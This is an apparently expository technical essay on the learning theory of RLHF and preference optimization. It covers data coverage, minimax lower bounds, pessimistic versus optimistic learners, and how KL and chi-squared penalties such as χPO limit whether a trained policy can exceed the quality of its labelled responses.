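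A developer could allow for the interaction by adding a third feature that is 1 only when both others are. No existing comparison would give information about that feature's weight, so the norm for (1, 1) would grow without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Whether the dataset covers (1, 1) therefore depends on the choice of features, which the developer has to defend. A few new labels would help a great deal, since the norm with three features would be 10 if 1% of the comparisons set (1, 1) against (0, 0).

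At the other extreme, each response may have its own feature, so its reward is unrelated to the others'. Zhu and colleagues explain that coverage then depends on chains of comparisons. If labellers compared A with B and B with C, the data give information about the difference in reward between A and C. A response that appears in no comparison isn't linked to any other, so the data don't cover it.

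Real features fall between these extremes. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that practical sets of prompts are too uniform to span the whole feature space. They assume that the part of any feature vector outside the span of the data shrinks as the dataset grows, and prove that the learned policy's loss then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts. They treat the true rewards as known, so the result addresses coverage by prompts but not uncertainty in human labels. It suggests that a direction missing from the data does little harm as long as the features of new responses have only a small component along it, but a beyond-human response could have a large one.

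### When another model generated the data

Developers often reuse comparisons of responses generated by other models. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, point out that coverage then depends on the distribution that produced the data, while the usual penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. A policy's distance from the starting model therefore doesn't determine whether the data cover it.

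In one of their examples, more than half of the data concern the best of three responses, and only one comparison includes a poor response. If the poor response wins that comparison by luck, DPO loses more than 0.15 compared with the best policy in its class. The chance of this is at least about 10%, however large the dataset is. χPO also fails this way for some settings of its penalty. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which assumes that the reference policy generated the data.

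The starting model may itself lack coverage if the labelled responses come from another source. When they come from the reference policy, that policy has a coefficient of 1, and the theorem for χPO implies that training can't make it much worse. Rashidinejad and Tian describe a case without this protection, in which the starting model already favours the best response but the data rarely include it. A few unlucky labels can then make training reduce that response's probability. Their own pessimistic method, POWER, can lose more than 0.2 in this example, even though they prove that it competes with the best policy the data cover.

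### What a comparison can reveal

Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so a pair of responses adds nothing about a quality that both share. In an example from Lee and colleagues, 1% of responses have a certain quality, so only about 2% of pairs contain one response with it and one without. The coverage norm for a response that has the quality, measured from one that lacks it, is then 7.1. If half of all responses had the quality, the norm would be 1.41. Beyond-human responses may well be rare in this way.

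Collecting more responses to the same prompts gives more pairs to compare, and Lee and colleagues tested whether this helps. They had a small language model write 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with existing reward models. They then trained some predictors on the scores and others on the differences between scores for the same prompt. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, the predictors trained on differences chose better responses than those trained on scores, and with 512 they lost 10% to 24% less reward. These were numerical scores from models, so the experiment doesn't show how many human comparisons would be needed. Lee and colleagues also caution that extra responses to old prompts give no information about new prompts unless the two share some structure.

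Tasks with many steps add a difficulty if labellers compare only whole attempts, or *trajectories*. Zhan and colleagues prove that the data can cover each step of the best policy and still contain no information about which policy is best. A two-step version of their construction has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and two possibilities for which one earns a reward.

| Attempt | Share of the data | Total reward if only $a$ earns 1 | Total reward if only $b$ earns 1 |
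|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | Half | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, then $a$ | Half | 1 | 1 |
| $a$, then $a$ | None | 2 | 0 |
| $b$, then $b$ | None | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so the best policy has a density ratio of 2 per step under either truth. But every labelled attempt earns a total of 1, so each label is equally likely to go either way under both truths. Any policy's values under the two truths add up to 2, while the best policy for each truth earns 2. The learner must therefore fall at least 1 short of the best policy under one of the truths, however many labels it has. If it observed the reward at each step, a single attempt would reveal which truth holds.

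The argument works for every per-step ratio above 1, but the loss it proves shrinks as the ratio approaches 1. According to one of the paper's propositions, the ratio for whole trajectories can be as large as $C^H$ when the per-step ratio is $C$ over $H$ steps. But in the example meant to prove this, the comparator's trajectory never appears in the data, so the ratio is infinite. This mistake doesn't affect the lower bound, which uses a separate construction.

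An example from Jiang and Xie does produce a ratio of $C^H$. If the data policy chooses between two actions at random for ten steps, a comparator that always takes the same action has a ratio of 2 per step and $2^{10}$ = 1,024 for the whole trajectory. Comparisons of whole trajectories can still cover this comparator well. If the total reward is a sum of separate rewards for the ten steps, and $v$ is the average feature vector of the data, the feature norm is only about 2.2. Without any assumption about structure, the matching figure is the square root of the trajectory ratio, which is 32. The data therefore need to cover whole trajectories only where the labelled ones can't be used to work out the reward for each step. In the two-step example they can't be used for this at all, because both labelled attempts contain one $a$ and one $b$.

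Zhan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for labels on single steps, where labellers compare two actions at the same point in a task and judge how well each would turn out if the best actions followed. The data then need to cover mainly the situations that the best policy reaches, rather than its whole trajectories. The guarantee also requires that the best action is rarely only slightly better than the alternatives. In a long task, people may find it harder to compare single actions this way than to judge two finished attempts.

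If each response is a single answer to a prompt, none of this adds a new condition, because the density ratio already compares whole responses.

### When no single reward explains the labels

So far, we have assumed that one true reward explains all the labels. But real preferences can fail to fit any single reward, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Theorists then look for a *minimax winner*, a policy with the highest possible win rate against the rival that beats it most often. If the rivals include every mixture of responses, no rival beats a minimax winner more than half the time.

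Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough in this setting. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences. Each has a minimax winner whose largest density ratio is at most 2, and the learner knows that one of the two sets of preferences is correct. Every algorithm still has an expected gap of at least 1/8 on one of the problems, however large the dataset. The gap measures how strongly the best rival beats the learned policy. It is zero for a minimax winner and 2 if some rival always wins.

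A small invented example shows why. The data contain only responses A and B, in equal numbers, and labellers are evenly split between them. Nobody has labelled C, and there are two possibilities:

| Pair | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Even | Even |
| A against C | A wins 75% | C always wins |
| B against C | C always wins | B wins 75% |

Under the first possibility no rival beats A, and under the second no rival beats B. A and B both have a density ratio of 2, but we can't tell from the labels which possibility is true. The safest choice is to give each of the three responses a third of the time, and even then some rival wins 58% of the comparisons, a gap of 1/3.

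This couldn't happen with a single reward, because if A and B had equal rewards, they would do equally well against C, and the learner could safely choose either. Without one, how hard a policy is to beat depends on how it does against every rival, including those the data don't cover.

Huang and colleagues show that a condition weaker than coverage of all policies is enough to solve the problem. For any policy that training might produce, the data must cover some rival that does almost as well against it as the best rival does. Under this condition, their repeated version of χPO has a small gap. The example violates the condition because C is the only response that beats A or B.

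If labels come from people with conflicting standards, showing that the data cover a beyond-human comparator may not be enough to support a guarantee for it. The developer would also need evidence about the comparator's strongest rivals.

### Checking a beyond-human comparator

To find out whether the data cover a beyond-human comparator, a developer can first check who or what generated the labelled responses. If people wrote all of them, the density ratio is infinite, because by definition no person could have written the comparator's responses. If a model generated them, the developer needs to estimate how often it gives a beyond-human response to prompts of the relevant kind. On tasks with checkable answers, the developer could sample many responses and count how many are beyond-human. An average over all prompts isn't enough, because the model may succeed often on some prompts and never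 on others. The ratio would then be infinite for a comparator that succeeds on all of them.

Suppose the rate of beyond-human responses is 1% on every prompt. The ratio is then 100, and 10,000 comparisons contain about 200 beyond-human responses, nearly all of them paired with an ordinary response.

Those roughly 200 pairs bear directly on the comparator's advantage, so the developer should check whether their labels carry information about it. If labellers can't recognize the better response, they choose at random, as in the two-step example, and a density ratio of 100 doesn't help. This problem becomes central for systems beyond human ability. For long tasks, the developer also needs to check whether labellers compared attempts that differ in the steps that matter. If labellers disagree in ways that no single reward can explain, the developer should also check the comparator's strongest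 rivals.

If the density ratio is infinite or too large, the case for coverage depends on structure that carries over from labelled responses to unlabelled ones. The developer should list the qualities that would make a response beyond-human and check that each one differs between the two responses in some labelled pairs. The developer should then work out how strong an interaction between these qualities would overturn the conclusion. In the two-feature example, an interaction of −0.4 would make (1, 1) no better than (1, 0). A developer who can't rule out an interaction that strong should collect comparisons that include the combination, since more comparisons of the separate features wouldn't detect it.

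The training method must also have a theorem that uses this structure. Huang and colleagues measure coverage for χPO by density ratios alone, and they write that their techniques do not appear to work with tighter measures that reflect the structure of the rewards. Their theorem gives no guarantee for a comparator with an infinite density ratio, even if the features cover it well.

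## Reading the impossibility results

The guarantees so far set a minimum on the learned policy's value. A capability ceiling would require an upper bound on that value. The closest candidates are *minimax lower bounds*, which are proofs that every algorithm errs by at least a stated amount on some problem in a class. The error is usually *regret*, the gap in value between the learned policy and the best policy for the problem.

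A minimax lower bound has the form

$$\inf_{\text{algorithms}}\;\sup_{\text{problems}}\;\text{regret} \;\ge\; \varepsilon.$$

The theorem shows that for every algorithm there is a problem on which that algorithm's regret is at least $\varepsilon$. The problem is chosen after the algorithm, so another algorithm may fail on a different problem.

A ceiling on the policy that can be trained would need the quantifiers in the reverse order, with a single problem on which every algorithm has regret of at least $\varepsilon$. No such problem exists, because an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns a given problem's best policy has zero regret on that problem, though it may do terribly on others.

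### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose labellers compared response A so often that its reward is known to be 0.80, the highest of any labelled response. Nobody labelled response U. Its reward is 0.95 in the "high world" and 0.05 in the "low world".

No label involves U, so both worlds produce the same data. An algorithm therefore chooses U with the same probability $p$ in both. Its regret is $0.15(1-p)$ in the high world and $0.75p$ in the low world.

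| Chance of choosing U | Value, high world | Value, low world | Regret, high world | Regret, low world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.825 | 0.675 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 |

The two regrets are equal at $p = 1/6$. A lower $p$ raises the regret in the high world, and a higher $p$ raises it in the low world. So given these data, every algorithm has a regret of at least 0.125 in one of the worlds and cannot guarantee less.

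Another way to prove this is to give the high world a probability of 5/6. U's expected reward is then 0.80, the same as A's, and every algorithm has an average regret of exactly 0.125, so its regret must be at least 0.125 in one of the worlds. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) use this kind of argument to prove a more general lower bound in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

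The limit of 0.125 is compatible with a policy better than every labelled response. An algorithm that always chooses U has no regret in the high world, where its policy is worth 0.95. The data don't show which world is real, so they can't justify this choice in advance, but an algorithm can still make it.

A pessimistic learner never chooses U, because U's lower bound of 0.05 is below A's 0.80. Choosing A gives the best worst-case value, 0.80, but not the lowest worst-case regret. Jiang and Xie illustrate the same contrast with two options that have equal worst-case regret. A learner that maximizes its worst-case return picks one of them, while picking between them at random halves the worst-case regret.

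The lower bound also doesn't depend on how likely each world is. If the probability of the high world is above 5/6, U has the higher expected reward. The labels can't provide this probability, but other evidence might, such as how often similar responses turned out to be good.

New labels would also change the bound. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, U beats A in about 54% of comparisons in the high world and 32% in the low world, so about 55 comparisons of U with A are enough to tell the worlds apart with a 5% chance of error in either world. An algorithm that used those labels would have a regret below 0.04 in both worlds.

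The impossibility result of Huang and colleagues for preferences that fit no single reward has the same form.

### Bounds that shrink as data accumulate

The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, their Theorem 3.10, is about how fast a learner can approach the optimal policy. It covers problems with linear rewards in which the optimal policy's coverage norm, measured with $v = 0$, is at most some number $\Lambda$. For a suitably difficult choice of features, every algorithm loses at least a constant times

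$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

on some problem in the class. The theorem requires more than six features, a $\Lambda$ of at least 2, and at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$ comparisons.

With 100 features and $\Lambda = 2$, the expression is 0.2 for 10,000 comparisons, 0.1 for 40,000 and 0.02 for a million. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so only the ratios between these values are informative. They show that the unavoidable loss shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

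The pessimistic method achieves this rate up to constant factors, so on these problems it approaches the best policy, even if no one labelled that policy's responses. If the best responses were beyond human ability and the features covered them, the theorem would not rule out the learner approaching them.

The bound stays constant only if coverage gets worse as the dataset grows, with $\Lambda$ increasing in proportion to $\sqrt{n/d}$. A lower bound from Rashidinejad and colleagues shows what happens then. They assume that the learner observes rewards directly, that the problem has a single prompt, and that the best option has a probability of at least $1/C^\star$ under the distribution that generates the data. If $C^\star$ is at least 2, every algorithm has an average regret on some problem of at least a constant times

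$$\min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, the expression is 0.1 when $C^\star$ is 100 and 1 when $C^\star$ is 10,000. In the second case the dataset may contain the best option only once on average, and quite possibly not at all. The learner is then in much the same position as in the two-world example.

This is the strongest support these bounds give to the ceiling reading, because the unavoidable worst-case regret no longer shrinks. But the theorem still rules out only an algorithm that does well on every problem with such poor coverage, so an algorithm could still pick the missing best option on the problem at hand.

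The bound for several prompts also depends on how unrelated the prompts can be. With $S$ prompts it is of order

$$\min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star - 1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

Even if an expert generated all the data and $C^\star$ is 1, the term $S/N$ remains. It comes from prompts whose best response happens to be missing from the dataset. With 1,000 prompts and 10,000 observations, it is 0.1. The problem class includes cases where an answer to one prompt gives no information about any other. A language model that generalizes between prompts can do better where prompts are related.

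The class also determines which algorithm is best. If there is only one prompt and the best option makes up more than half of the data, a learner can pick the most common option, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that its average regret is exponentially small. If the best option makes up two-thirds of the data, the regret is at most about 0.003 after 100 observations. For a pessimistic learner, they prove a rate of only about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and no setting of its penalty is optimal both in this case and when $C^\star$ is 6.

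With more than one prompt, the ranking reverses. Pessimism is close to optimal, while picking the most common response to each prompt can lose at least $C^\star - 1$ for $C^\star$ between 1 and 2, however much data there are. Whether an algorithm is minimax optimal therefore depends on the class of problems considered.

### Whether pessimism is the best effort

Jin and colleagues claim that, given the dataset, no other policy can do better than the pessimistic one. They base this claim on their Theorem 4.7, which compares an algorithm's loss with a measure of how uncertain the optimal policy's value remains given the data. In the simplest case, with one decision and unrelated options, this measure is $1/\sqrt{N^\star + 1}$, where $N^\star$ is the number of times the best option appears in the dataset. The measure is 1 if the option never appears and 0.1 if it appears 99 times.

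The theorem shows that for any algorithm, there is a problem and a dataset for which the loss is, on average, at least a constant times this measure. The dataset can therefore depend on the algorithm, whereas the "best effort" claim compares policies on a dataset that is already fixed. In the high world, the policy that always chooses U does better than the pessimistic one on the same data.

Jin and colleagues also explain that their learned policy can outperform the policy that generated the data, because observations of poor options lower that policy's value but not the learned policy's.

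Xiao and colleagues challenge the idea that minimax optimality favours pessimism at all. In their setting, the learner has observed each of $k$ options at least once and must choose one. Option $i$ has $n_i$ observed rewards, and the learner picks the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average observed reward} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero makes it greedy. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the adjustment is no larger than the usual confidence interval.

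The class of problems fixes the number of observations of each option but allows any option to be the best, including the one with the fewest observations. Every algorithm therefore has worst-case regret of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of observations, and all three kinds of rule come within a logarithmic factor of this bound. If $n_{\min}$ is 1, the bound is a constant, so even picking at random comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case regret, because average rewards lie between 0 and 1.

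This doesn't contradict the results in which greedy rules fail and pessimism succeeds. Those results assume that the data cover the best option well, so a greedy rule that picks a rarely observed option because its estimated value is too high makes an avoidable mistake. Without this assumption, a rarely observed option may be the best one, and a pessimistic rule may be wrong to avoid it.

Rules with the same worst case can behave very differently on a particular problem. According to Xiao and colleagues' bounds, pessimism does well if the data contain many observations of at least one good option. Optimism does well if there is a good option and the data contain many observations of everything worse. If the data contain many observations of every bad option and hardly any of the good ones, a pessimistic rule picks a bad option, while an optimistic rule picks a good one.

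Simulations with 100 options were consistent with this result. Pessimism had the lowest regret when the data concentrated on the best or tenth-best option, while optimism did when the data contained few observations of the good options and many of the rest.

Xiao and colleagues also ask which situation is more common. When five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited observations and the other five have one each, the regret bound for pessimism is lower than the one for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options, it is lower in 50% of cases. Their simulations show the same trend in actual regret as the number of options grows.

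The case against plain optimism is even stronger for language models, because nearly all possible responses to a prompt are unlabelled and nearly all of those are bad. An optimistic rule that treated responses as unrelated would therefore probably choose nonsense. Pessimism is a sensible default because good unlabelled responses are so rare, but some of them may still be better than every labelled one.

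One objection is that the algorithm that ignores the data is a trick, and that a ceiling could still hold for sensible algorithms. Xiao and colleagues test a version of this idea by considering only algorithms whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest regret that any of these algorithms achieves on it.

No single algorithm can stay within a constant factor of the benchmark on every problem. The proof uses two options and a rule that gives one of them a head start. The head start is small enough to keep the rule's worst case near the minimum, but it greatly reduces regret when the favoured option is better. A rule that favours the other option does the same on the mirror-image problems, and no algorithm can match both rules. So even among sensible algorithms, a worst-case bound doesn't limit what one of them can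 achieve on a particular problem.

The phrase "arbitrarily larger regret" in the paper's abstract refers to a ratio, and both regrets in the construction can be tiny. For example, with 100 observations of each option and average rewards of 1 and 0, a rule with no head start picks the wrong option in fewer than one in a trillion datasets. The two-world example has a large absolute difference because nobody observed U.

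Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion that favours pessimism. They divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the data. Pessimism keeps this ratio below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of observations, while greedy and optimistic rules can exceed any such limit. Pessimism is therefore the right choice for a developer whose priority is avoiding losses where the data are informative about the best policy, and who accepts missed opportunities elsewhere.

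### Whether a policy can outperform its data

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), a survey of offline reinforcement learning theory for practitioners, comes closest to stating outright a limit on the policy that can be trained. It states that "no algorithm can learn a policy that outperforms the behaviours" in a dataset without further interaction.

The sentence appears in a discussion of *all-policy realizability*, the assumption that the learner's class of functions can represent the value function of every policy, though each policy may need its own weights. Che argues that the learner then can't infer anything about one policy from the returns of another, so it can't work out how to reach high rewards unless the data contain a path to them.

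Che supports this discussion with a lower bound from earlier work. In tasks with $d$ features and $H$ successive decisions, the number of samples needed for a loss of at most 0.5 can grow as $(d/2)^H$, even if the data cover every direction in the feature space. With 20 features, $(d/2)^H$ is ten for one decision and ten billion for ten decisions.

As printed, this theorem has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It describes one problem on which every algorithm needs that many samples, but an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the right policy for that problem needs none. Che gives the correct order earlier in the tutorial: for every algorithm, there is a problem it can't solve with fewer samples.

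The argument about separate policies also fails when there is only one decision, as in theories that treat a whole response as a single choice. The value of a response is then its reward, whichever policy produced it, so all policies share one value function. The example with a correct calculation and a clear explanation satisfies all-policy realizability when the reward is linear. In that example, the best labelled response was worth 0.5, and a pessimistic learner chose an unlabelled one worth 0.9.

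In longer tasks, the missing information is a real obstacle to proving a guarantee, but an algorithm may still choose a better course of action that the data don't show. This is consistent with Che's later wording, which limits only what can be proved: the learned policy "cannot be guaranteed to outperform" the best policy in the dataset.

Different assumptions can remove an impossibility. Che describes a result where learning remains hard even though the data cover every policy, because the dataset may include situations that no policy can reach. Che's example is a cleaning robot that someone has placed on a shelf. The learner has no way to distinguish this situation from ones the robot could reach by itself, so the data from the shelf distort its estimates. If the dataset instead consists of complete attempts by a policy acting in the real environment, a manageable number of them is enough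 to find a near-optimal policy.

The ceiling reading also enters the tutorial through its notation. When the data cover a policy $\pi$, Che states the goal of offline learning as

$$|J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)| \le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a learned policy that is 0.2 better than $\pi$ misses this goal. The theorem that follows, which Che takes from Jin and colleagues, has no absolute value and bounds only $J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$. For the better policy, this difference is −0.2, which satisfies the bound.

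## Finding the limits set by the training method

The theorems don't limit how good the learned policy can be, but the methods they describe can. The clearest case is a pessimistic learner whose possible responses share no structure, so that labels on one response give no information about another. This learner never chooses an unlabelled response when a labelled one has a higher lower bound, however good the unlabelled one is, as with response U in the two-world example.

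When responses share no features, pessimistic RLHF does limit the policy that can be trained. The learned policy can't be better than the best labelled response, and more labels on the same responses don't raise that limit. The limit disappears once responses share features, as in the example where a pessimistic learner chose an unlabelled response that combined a correct calculation with a clear explanation.

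Developers rarely compute a lower bound for each of a language model's responses. Instead, they usually penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and the form of the penalty determines how common a rare response can become.

### The KL penalty

The usual penalty is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's own responses. Training maximizes the predicted reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. For a reward function $r$, the best policy is

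$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, the penalized policy multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

A response that the reference policy never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero. For other responses, if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the density ratio can't exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, which is a loose cap on the policy.

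Suppose that one in a million of the reference policy's responses to a prompt is beyond-human, that these responses have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, and that the reward model is correct. The best penalized policy then gives a beyond-human response 2.2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

The gap in reward matters as much as $\beta$. If the other responses had a reward of 0.8, a $\beta$ of 0.05 would raise the share of beyond-human responses only to about 55 in a million, while a $\beta$ of 0.01 would raise it to 99.8%. The cap also matters for much rarer responses. If the reference policy produced beyond-human responses with probability $10^{-50}$, they would remain rarer than one in a million even with a $\beta$ of 0.01 and a reward gap of 1.

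### How much reward a given divergence allows

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a bound that is closer to a true ceiling. It assumes that rewards under the reference policy are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$. Every policy then satisfies

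$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Mroueh takes the inequality from a textbook on concentration inequalities. The proof starts from a standard fact about the KL divergence, that for every positive $\lambda$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\lambda r}].$$

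The sub-Gaussian assumption bounds the last term, so the gain is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. Minimizing this over $\lambda$ gives the square-root bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

Mroueh describes the bound as a barrier that no better algorithm can break. That is true for a given KL divergence, and it holds for the true reward as well as a learned one. But the developer controls the divergence through $\beta$, and even very large changes in the policy need little of it. In the one-in-a-million example, the smallest valid $\sigma^2$ is about 0.036:

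| Share of beyond-human responses | KL divergence | Largest gain the bound allows | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 6.2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| All | 13.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The divergence is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. A policy with a divergence of 13.8 nats can give only beyond-human responses and still satisfy the bound.

The bound also depends on assumptions about the reference policy. If that policy's rewards have a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, meaning it gives outstanding responses more often, the bound gains a term proportional to the divergence itself. Mroueh therefore suggests using a better reference policy as one way to raise the limit.

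Errors in a learned reward reduce the gain in true reward from training on it. Mroueh shows that if the learned reward overestimates the true reward by more as the policy moves away from the reference policy, the bound on the true gain is reduced by a term that grows with the divergence between the two policies. This matches the rise and fall of true quality in overoptimization experiments, but the size of the term comes from an assumption about how overestimation grows.

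### Why the KL penalty is too weak for pessimism

A penalty that acts as pessimism has to grow at least as fast as the possible error in the predicted reward. That error can grow with the square root of the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, the average density ratio over a policy's own responses. In the example, a policy that gives beyond-human responses half the time has a $C^\pi$ of about 250,000, so its predicted value could be wrong by 500 times the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses. If that typical error is 0.01, the possible error is larger than the whole reward scale. But the KL penalty for this policy is $6.2\beta$, or only 0.062 if $\beta$ is 0.01.

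*Best-of-n sampling* shows the same mismatch. This method draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Mroueh proves that its KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and a related bound in the paper implies that $C^\pi$ is at most about $n/2$. Going from a thousand samples to a million raises the KL limit from 5.9 to 12.8 and the $C^\pi$ limit from about 500 to about 500,000.

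Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a problem that has one prompt, four responses and two candidate reward functions.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward if the first candidate is true | Reward if the second is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

With $n$ comparisons, the data contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ about 14% of the time. The labels then fit both candidates equally well, and the fitting step may pick the wrong one.

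Suppose that $n$ is 10,000, the first candidate is true, and the fitting step picks the second. With $\beta = 0.01$, the best KL-penalized policy almost always answers with $a_2$, which has zero reward, and so loses 0.5 compared with $a_0$. Strengthening the KL penalty can reduce this loss only to about 0.01. With the same $\beta$, χPO answers with $a_2$ about 0.24% of the time and loses about 0.001.

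If the fitting step had picked the right candidate, the KL-penalized policy would have answered with $a_1$ and gained 0.5, while χPO would have gained about 0.001. The KL-penalized policy acts on the fitted reward, so its result depends on whether that reward is right. χPO barely acts on it in either case, which limits both the possible loss and the possible gain.

### How χPO works

χPO, short for χ²-Preference Optimization, changes how the DPO loss relates a policy to a reward. In DPO, the reward implied by a policy is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. Huang and colleagues replace the logarithm with the *link function*

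$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

Training then chooses the policy in the class $\Pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{(x,\,a_+,\,a_-)} \log s\!\left(\mathrm{clip}\!\left[\beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)}\right) - \beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right)\right]\right),$$

where $a_+$ is the preferred response, $a_-$ is the rejected one, $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula, and "clip" limits the difference to between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$.

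The extra $z$ hardly matters for small density ratios but dominates for large ones. Suppose a response should have a reward 1 higher than a response whose density ratio is 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, its density ratio would be $e^{100}$ under DPO and about 96 under χPO.

The link function comes from a penalty that adds the *χ² divergence* to the KL divergence. The χ² divergence is half the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1, measured over the reference policy's responses. It is closely related to the coverage coefficient:

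$$C^\pi = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

χPO therefore penalizes the same quantity that appears in its guarantee. The KL part has a technical purpose. With the χ² part alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards can no longer be recovered from the policy. The KL part keeps all probabilities positive, and Huang and colleagues obtain the same guarantee if they give it a much smaller weight.

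### The guarantee and the choice of β

The guarantee, Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues, rests on two assumptions in addition to Bradley-Terry labels. The class $\Pi$ must contain the policy that is best for the true reward under the combined penalty. And for every policy in the class, the implied rewards of any two responses to a prompt must differ by at most some $V_{\max}$. Let

$$\varepsilon = V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

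which limits the typical error of the fitted reward on the reference policy's responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator $\pi$ then satisfies, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon + \beta\, C^\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The first term is the possible error in the comparator's predicted value. The second is the bias from the penalty, which makes a distant comparator look worse than it is. The third is the remaining overoptimization.

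The third term shows why the χ² penalty works. If the learned policy's coverage coefficient is $\hat C$, its predicted value may be too high by about $\sqrt{\hat C}\,\varepsilon$, while the penalty subtracts about $\beta\hat C/2$. The penalty grows faster than the error as $\hat C$ increases, so the error minus the penalty never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. A KL penalty may grow only with the logarithm of $\hat C$, so it gives no such limit.

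A large $\beta$ increases the second term and a small $\beta$ increases the third. If the developer has a particular comparator in mind, the best choice is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^\pi}$, which makes all three terms equal. Otherwise, the developer can set $\beta$ to about $\varepsilon$. In both cases $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Huang and colleagues prove that some setting gives the better rate for all comparators at once, if the policies come from a class of reward models. But that setting depends on the unknown values and coverage of policies, and they have no method for finding it from data.

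### A cap of about 1 + R_max/β

Proposition 4.2 of Huang and colleagues limits the density ratios of the best policy under the combined penalty. Up to constants,

$$e^{-R_{\max}/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}.$$

The upper limit has a short proof. Density ratios average 1 over the reference policy's responses, so some response $b$ has a ratio of at most 1, and $\phi$ of that ratio is at most 1. Any other response has a reward at most $R_{\max}$ higher than that of $b$, so $\phi$ of its ratio is at most $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. If the ratio is above 1, its logarithm is positive, so the ratio itself is below this limit.

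This really is a ceiling on the policy. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, no response can become more than 101 times as likely as under the reference policy. The penalized policy can therefore be no better than one that always gives the best hundredth or so of the reference policy's responses. In the one-in-a-million example, the two penalties have very different effects:

| $\beta$ | Largest ratio, KL | Beyond-human share, KL | Largest ratio, χ² and KL | Beyond-human share, χ² and KL |
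|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 11 | 9 in a million |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 21 | 18 in a million |
| 0.01 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ | Nearly 100% | 101 | 96 in a million |

The reward model is correct in this example, so the combined penalty loses almost all of the achievable reward. Even with $\beta = 0.01$, the share of beyond-human responses rises only to about one in ten thousand. Raising that share to one half would add a χ² penalty of about 125,000 times $\beta$, or 1,250, for a reward gain of 0.5.

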